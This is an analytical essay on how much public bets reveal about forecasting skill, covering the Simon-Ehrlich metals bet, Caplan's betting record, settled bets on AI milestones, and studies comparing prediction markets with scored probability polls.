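The best-known example of people reading too much into a bet is Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon's bet on metal prices. Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, argued that natural resources were becoming scarcer. Simon, an economist, replied that their prices should then be rising, and challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw material and any date more than a year away. With help from John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose equal dollar amounts of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich and Simon signed the bet on 29 September 1980. Simon would win if the basket cost less after inflation ten years later, and Ehrlich if it cost more. By 1990 the price of all five metals had fallen.

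Most environmental economics textbooks tell the story, and some commentators treat it as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, checked how the bet would have turned out in other years. They used American prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2007, simulated buying a basket every year, and tracked each basket's price over ten years and over 25.

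| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of starting years | 98 | 83 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Average return for Ehrlich | 10.5% | 13.8% |

The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich out of the 98. Simon did better in earlier reruns. Kiel and colleagues cite one in which he would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century, and another in which he would have won again from 1990 to 2000.

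In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated the bet as an investment in which Simon sold the metals short. According to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), they simulated price movements many times, and Simon won only 37% of the bets. They also thought he took a needless risk by letting Ehrlich pick a few metals, since a basket of many resources would have followed the general trend more closely. With a broader basket, Simon would still have won in the 1980s, but Ehrlich would have paid a few hundred dollars less.

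The reruns show that the winner depended heavily on the starting year. They don't show that Ehrlich was right, because the 98 ten-year periods overlap, and 108 years contain only ten complete decades that don't. If a coin flip decided each decade, Ehrlich would win at least six of the ten about 38% of the time, so his winning 61% of the periods is compatible with neither man having an edge.

An onlooker in 1990 could have allowed for this without any reruns. Suppose Simon's theory made a fall in price over a given decade 60% likely, and Ehrlich's made it 40% likely. Simon's win is then 0.58 bits of evidence for his theory, enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 60% confidence in it. Recessions, cartels and speculation also affect metal prices, so a ratio much larger than 60 to 40 would be hard to defend.

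Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a rematch. *Truth Serum* recounts that in 1995 Ehrlich and Steve Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and that he refused them all, saying they weren't really about human well-being. That may have been true, but the original bet was on the prices of metals such as tungsten, which don't directly measure well-being either.

### From one win to a record

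Bryan Caplan accepts that a single bet shows little. In *What a Bet Shows*, published on Econlib, he compares it to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck. He argues that a betting record is more like a tennis ranking. When he wrote this, he had won 14 bets out of 14, and he thought someone with such a record "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

Onlookers can't tell how much a record of 14 wins out of 14 shows unless they know the odds. One explanation of the record is that the odds were fair, and another is that the winner knew every answer in advance. Each win at even odds doubles the odds in favour of the second explanation, so 14 wins supply 14 bits of evidence. If the bettor risks $10 to gain $1, each win multiplies those odds by only 1.1, and 14 wins supply less than two bits. With fair odds and no special knowledge, that bettor would win all 14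 bets more than a quarter of the time.

Bettors can also improve their records by choosing opponents who overrate themselves, whereas tennis players can't climb the rankings that way. Caplan's answer is his Bettors' Oath, a promise to bet on any public statement one makes or retract it. The oath helps by letting challengers pick the subject, but the person who takes it still decides what to say in public and can haggle over the odds.

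Choosing the questions can matter more than choosing opponents. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone who bets against dramatic change at even odds with excitable opponents can therefore build an impressive record while knowing little about the subjects. The habit fails when something dramatic does happen, as it did when Caplan misjudged ChatGPT after 24 straight wins.

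A single event can decide several bets. The Olympiad results of July 2025 went against both Christiano's forecast and Michael Vassar's $500 bet. Someone who had taken the other side of both, and of three more like them, could claim five wins, but onlookers should count these as one because the same surprise decided them all.

People hear most about the winners, who may just have been lucky. If a thousand people each made ten even bets, choosing sides by tossing a coin, about one would win all ten.

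*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether people who forecast well in one season also do so in the next. It uses data from a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Some participants traded on prediction markets and were ranked by earnings. Others stated probabilities in what the researchers call a *prediction poll* and were ranked by the quadratic rule. Each season had more than a hundred questions. The correlation between one season's rank and the next was 0.20 among 591 traders and 0.38 among 549 people who stated probabilities.

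The researchers had expected the gap, because one large bet can decide a trader's result for the season. Both figures leave out the top 2%, whom the organisers had promoted to a separate group, so they probably understate how long skill lasts. The best traders were skilled, and they later estimated probabilities as well as people promoted from the polls did. Still, if a trader's rank over a hundred questions predicts the next season's rank this weakly, a dozen hand-picked bets deserve less confidence than Caplan places in them.

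After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, Tyler Cowen objected that betting gives the winner a "celebratory mindset" and makes the discussion worse. Caplan replied that nobody has time to listen to everyone, so ranking people by accuracy is vital. This is a good argument for keeping score, but not an especially good one for using bets to do it, because scored probabilities produced the steadier ranking in the tournament.

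### The AI bets settled so far

The table lists public bets on AI, mostly recent, that now have a clear winner. It includes Christiano and Yudkowsky's opposing forecasts, although they staked no money.

| Made | Claim | Odds | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | A program will beat David Levy at chess within ten years | Even | Levy, who bet against it |
| Early 2022 | AI will be able to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | None (credences of 8% and at least 16%) | Yudkowsky, who thought it likelier |
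| April 2022 | At least two of seven AI milestones will happen before 2026 | Even | Tomás B., who bet on it |
| 2022 | An image generator will draw three of five odd scenes correctly by June 2025 | Even | Scott Alexander, who bet on it |
| March 2025 | AI will write papers fit for the *Annals of Mathematics* by March 2030 | 3:1, given by Litt | Besiroglu, who bet on it |
| 2025 | The AI market will crash by the end of 2026, as measured by company revenue | 5:1, given by Abramovitch | Abramovitch, who bet against it |

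The side with more faith in AI or in the companies selling it has won every bet settled since 2022. This record doesn't reliably show that people who bet on fast progress nearly always win, because their wins tend to be settled sooner than their losses. Someone who bets that AI will do something by 2030 can win as soon as it happens, but the opponent usually has to wait until 2030.

If twenty such bets were made in 2025 and each side eventually won ten, four of the ten wins for AI might come early, by the end of 2026. A table drawn up then would show four wins for AI and none for the sceptics, even though the two sides were equally good at forecasting. Litt's row records an early win of this kind. Marcus and Brundage's bet is missing from the table because it is still open, and Marcus can't win it before the end of 2027.

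A fairer count includes every bet whose deadline has passed, regardless of who won, and no others. Three of the bets in the table made since 2022 qualify, and the side that expected more from AI won all three. But these results overlap, so they provide less evidence than three independent wins would. An Olympiad gold was both one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones and the subject of Christiano's forecast, and all three results depended on rapid improvement in the same family of models.

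The table also leaves out bad forecasts that nobody bet on. Elon Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 would have given the sceptics a win if he had accepted Marcus's offer. Bets on extinction distort the count in the opposite direction, because only the people who bet on survival can collect.

The table supports the fairly narrow conclusion that several well-informed people in 2022 were too confident that AI would not do certain things within three or four years. The table can't show how often bets on fast progress succeed, and it would be a poor guide to the odds for 2030.

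### Does staking money improve judgement?

Small payments make partisans' survey answers less biased, but that doesn't show that bettors forecast better. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites during the 2003 American football season. TradeSports users bet their own money, while NewsFutures users traded play money, which the most successful could use to bid for a few prizes worth hundreds of dollars. The researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on game day for 208 games.

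Favourites on TradeSports, which used real money, won 65.9% of the time, while their average price implied 65.1%. On NewsFutures, which used play money, they won 66.8% of the time, while their average price implied 65.6%. The average error, meaning the probability a site's price implied for the losing team, was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures. That difference is well within the standard error of 0.016, and three other measures of accuracy also showed no significant gap. Both sites also did well in a forecasting contest where the researchers entered their prices, coming 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000, as the economist Christoph Siemroth notes.

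Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to the rich, who may have inherited their money. On a play-money site, traders can become rich only by predicting well. This explanation is plausible, but football was an easy test because fans have plenty of statistics and NewsFutures traders could look up the real-money odds. People betting on what AI will do in 2030 don't have such reliable odds to copy.

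The tournament on world politics offers better experiments, because its organisers assigned people to methods at random. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and his colleagues report on more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the polls were more accurate than the market when forecasters worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected for excessive caution. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, the stage that takes up most of a bet on technology. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that the comparison excluded superforecasters, so they can't explain the result.

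These markets also used play money, so the experiment compares trading with stating a probability and doesn't directly test the effect of risking one's savings. The result is evidence against the idea that people reveal useful beliefs only when they could lose something by trading.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed another difference by having the same people trade and state their beliefs. Before each trade, 535 volunteers had to state how likely they thought the event was. Over 113 questions, the combined beliefs had an average error of 0.210 on the quadratic scale, against 0.227 for market prices, a gap that could be chance. Averaging the prices with the beliefs also gave 0.210, and this improvement on prices alone was statistically significant, so the beliefs contained information that the prices lacked. In 16% of orders, the trader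 offered a price that would lose money according to the belief they had just stated. Some of these traders were probably paying to lock in a profit, but the orders are another reason for caution in inferring a belief directly from a bet.

Who makes the forecast seems to matter more than whether it is collected through a market or a poll. In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared small groups of forecasters from the top 2% with ordinary groups more than three times as large. The elite groups' errors were about 21% smaller. The difference between markets and polls was a third as large and not statistically significant.

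*Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) examines whether betting changes the bettor's opinions. For their first study, the researchers recruited 143 Americans, about half of whom didn't believe the world was warming, and gave those in the betting group $20 to bet on events such as next month's temperatures. Overall, betting had no effect on concern about climate change. Concern did rise among people who won more bets, but the researchers found this only by exploring the data.

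In the second, larger study, one group could bet daily for 35 days on climate events and another on sport and entertainment, again with $20 from the researchers. The climate bettors ended up slightly more concerned, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and slightly more supportive of action. They also knew more about the subject. Betting on climate explained between 1% and 7% of the differences in people's answers. This time, whether the climate bettors had won made no difference to their concern.

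Both groups had money at risk, so it's hard to attribute this change to the stakes. People who think about sea ice and heatwaves every day for a month may become more concerned whether they bet or not. The analysis also covered only the 664 of 1,005 participants who had bet often enough, and those who lost interest might have reacted differently. A third group that forecast the same questions without money would have been useful.

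None of these studies tested a named expert who risks their own money on a question that takes years to answer. But when researchers have compared methods, regular scoring and careful selection of forecasters have produced better forecasts, and real money hasn't.

### How well experts have forecast AI

Like the losers in the table, experts who forecast AI without betting have mostly expected too little progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, where people stake no money, were the best calibrated.

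The 2022 tournament produced a similar picture. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, or six bits, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. They weren't, because a better language model tends to do better on all of these tests. The choice of questions matters too. The experts look like much better forecasters on the AI questions alone, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from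 the air.

By the end of 2024, forecasters had largely stopped underestimating AI test scores. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result in 2025 was 40.7%. The median forecast was too high for one programming test and too low for a cybersecurity test. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. A bet on revenue would therefore have made these forecasters look far too cautious, even though they would have looked well informed if they had bet on a test score.

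### Bets, scores and debates

A scored forecast can do much of what a bet does, and anyone can make one without finding an opponent. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With base-two logarithms, the difference between two forecasters' totals is the number of bits by which the outcomes favor one over the other. Onlookers therefore don't have to calculate this themselves, and the scoring can cover hundreds of questions.

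It often takes many questions to show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky 16% to each of a long series of unrelated events, and that 16% of them happened. Yudkowsky would gain one bit from each event that happened and lose 0.13 bits on each that didn't, for an average gain of 0.05 bits per question. An onlooker who started undecided would need almost 90 questions to reach odds of 20:1 in Yudkowsky's favour. No pair of public bettors will negotiate terms 90 times, but a forecasting tournament can include that many questions in a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones between six and 24 months away, with records of each forecaster's accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel of experts on AI, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters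 Think About the Future of AI Research* sets out a plan to find the most accurate members and see what else they believe.

One advantage of a bet over a tournament is that two people who disagree have to accept the same wording. In an online tournament, two forecasters may both answer a question that neither thinks is important. People who have negotiated the terms of a bet, as Remmelt and Abramovitch did, find it harder to say afterwards that the question didn't test what they disagreed about, although many losers still try to.

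In a structured debate, participants examine the reasons behind their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They discussed the question at length and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the exercise as a study of the "limits" of such collaboration. The journalist Dylan Matthews observed that people's beliefs hadn't changed dramatically despite massive exposure to new information and contrary opinions.

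Two people can still use debate to find a question to bet on, and a bet can't explain why they disagree. But the gap between these two groups is too wide for either method to close soon. For a sceptic at 0.12% to reach 20%, the odds would have to double almost eight times. The Olympiad medal surprised nearly everyone who made a forecast in 2022, yet it shifted the odds between Christiano and Yudkowsky by only one doubling, and probably shifted the odds between their theories by much less.
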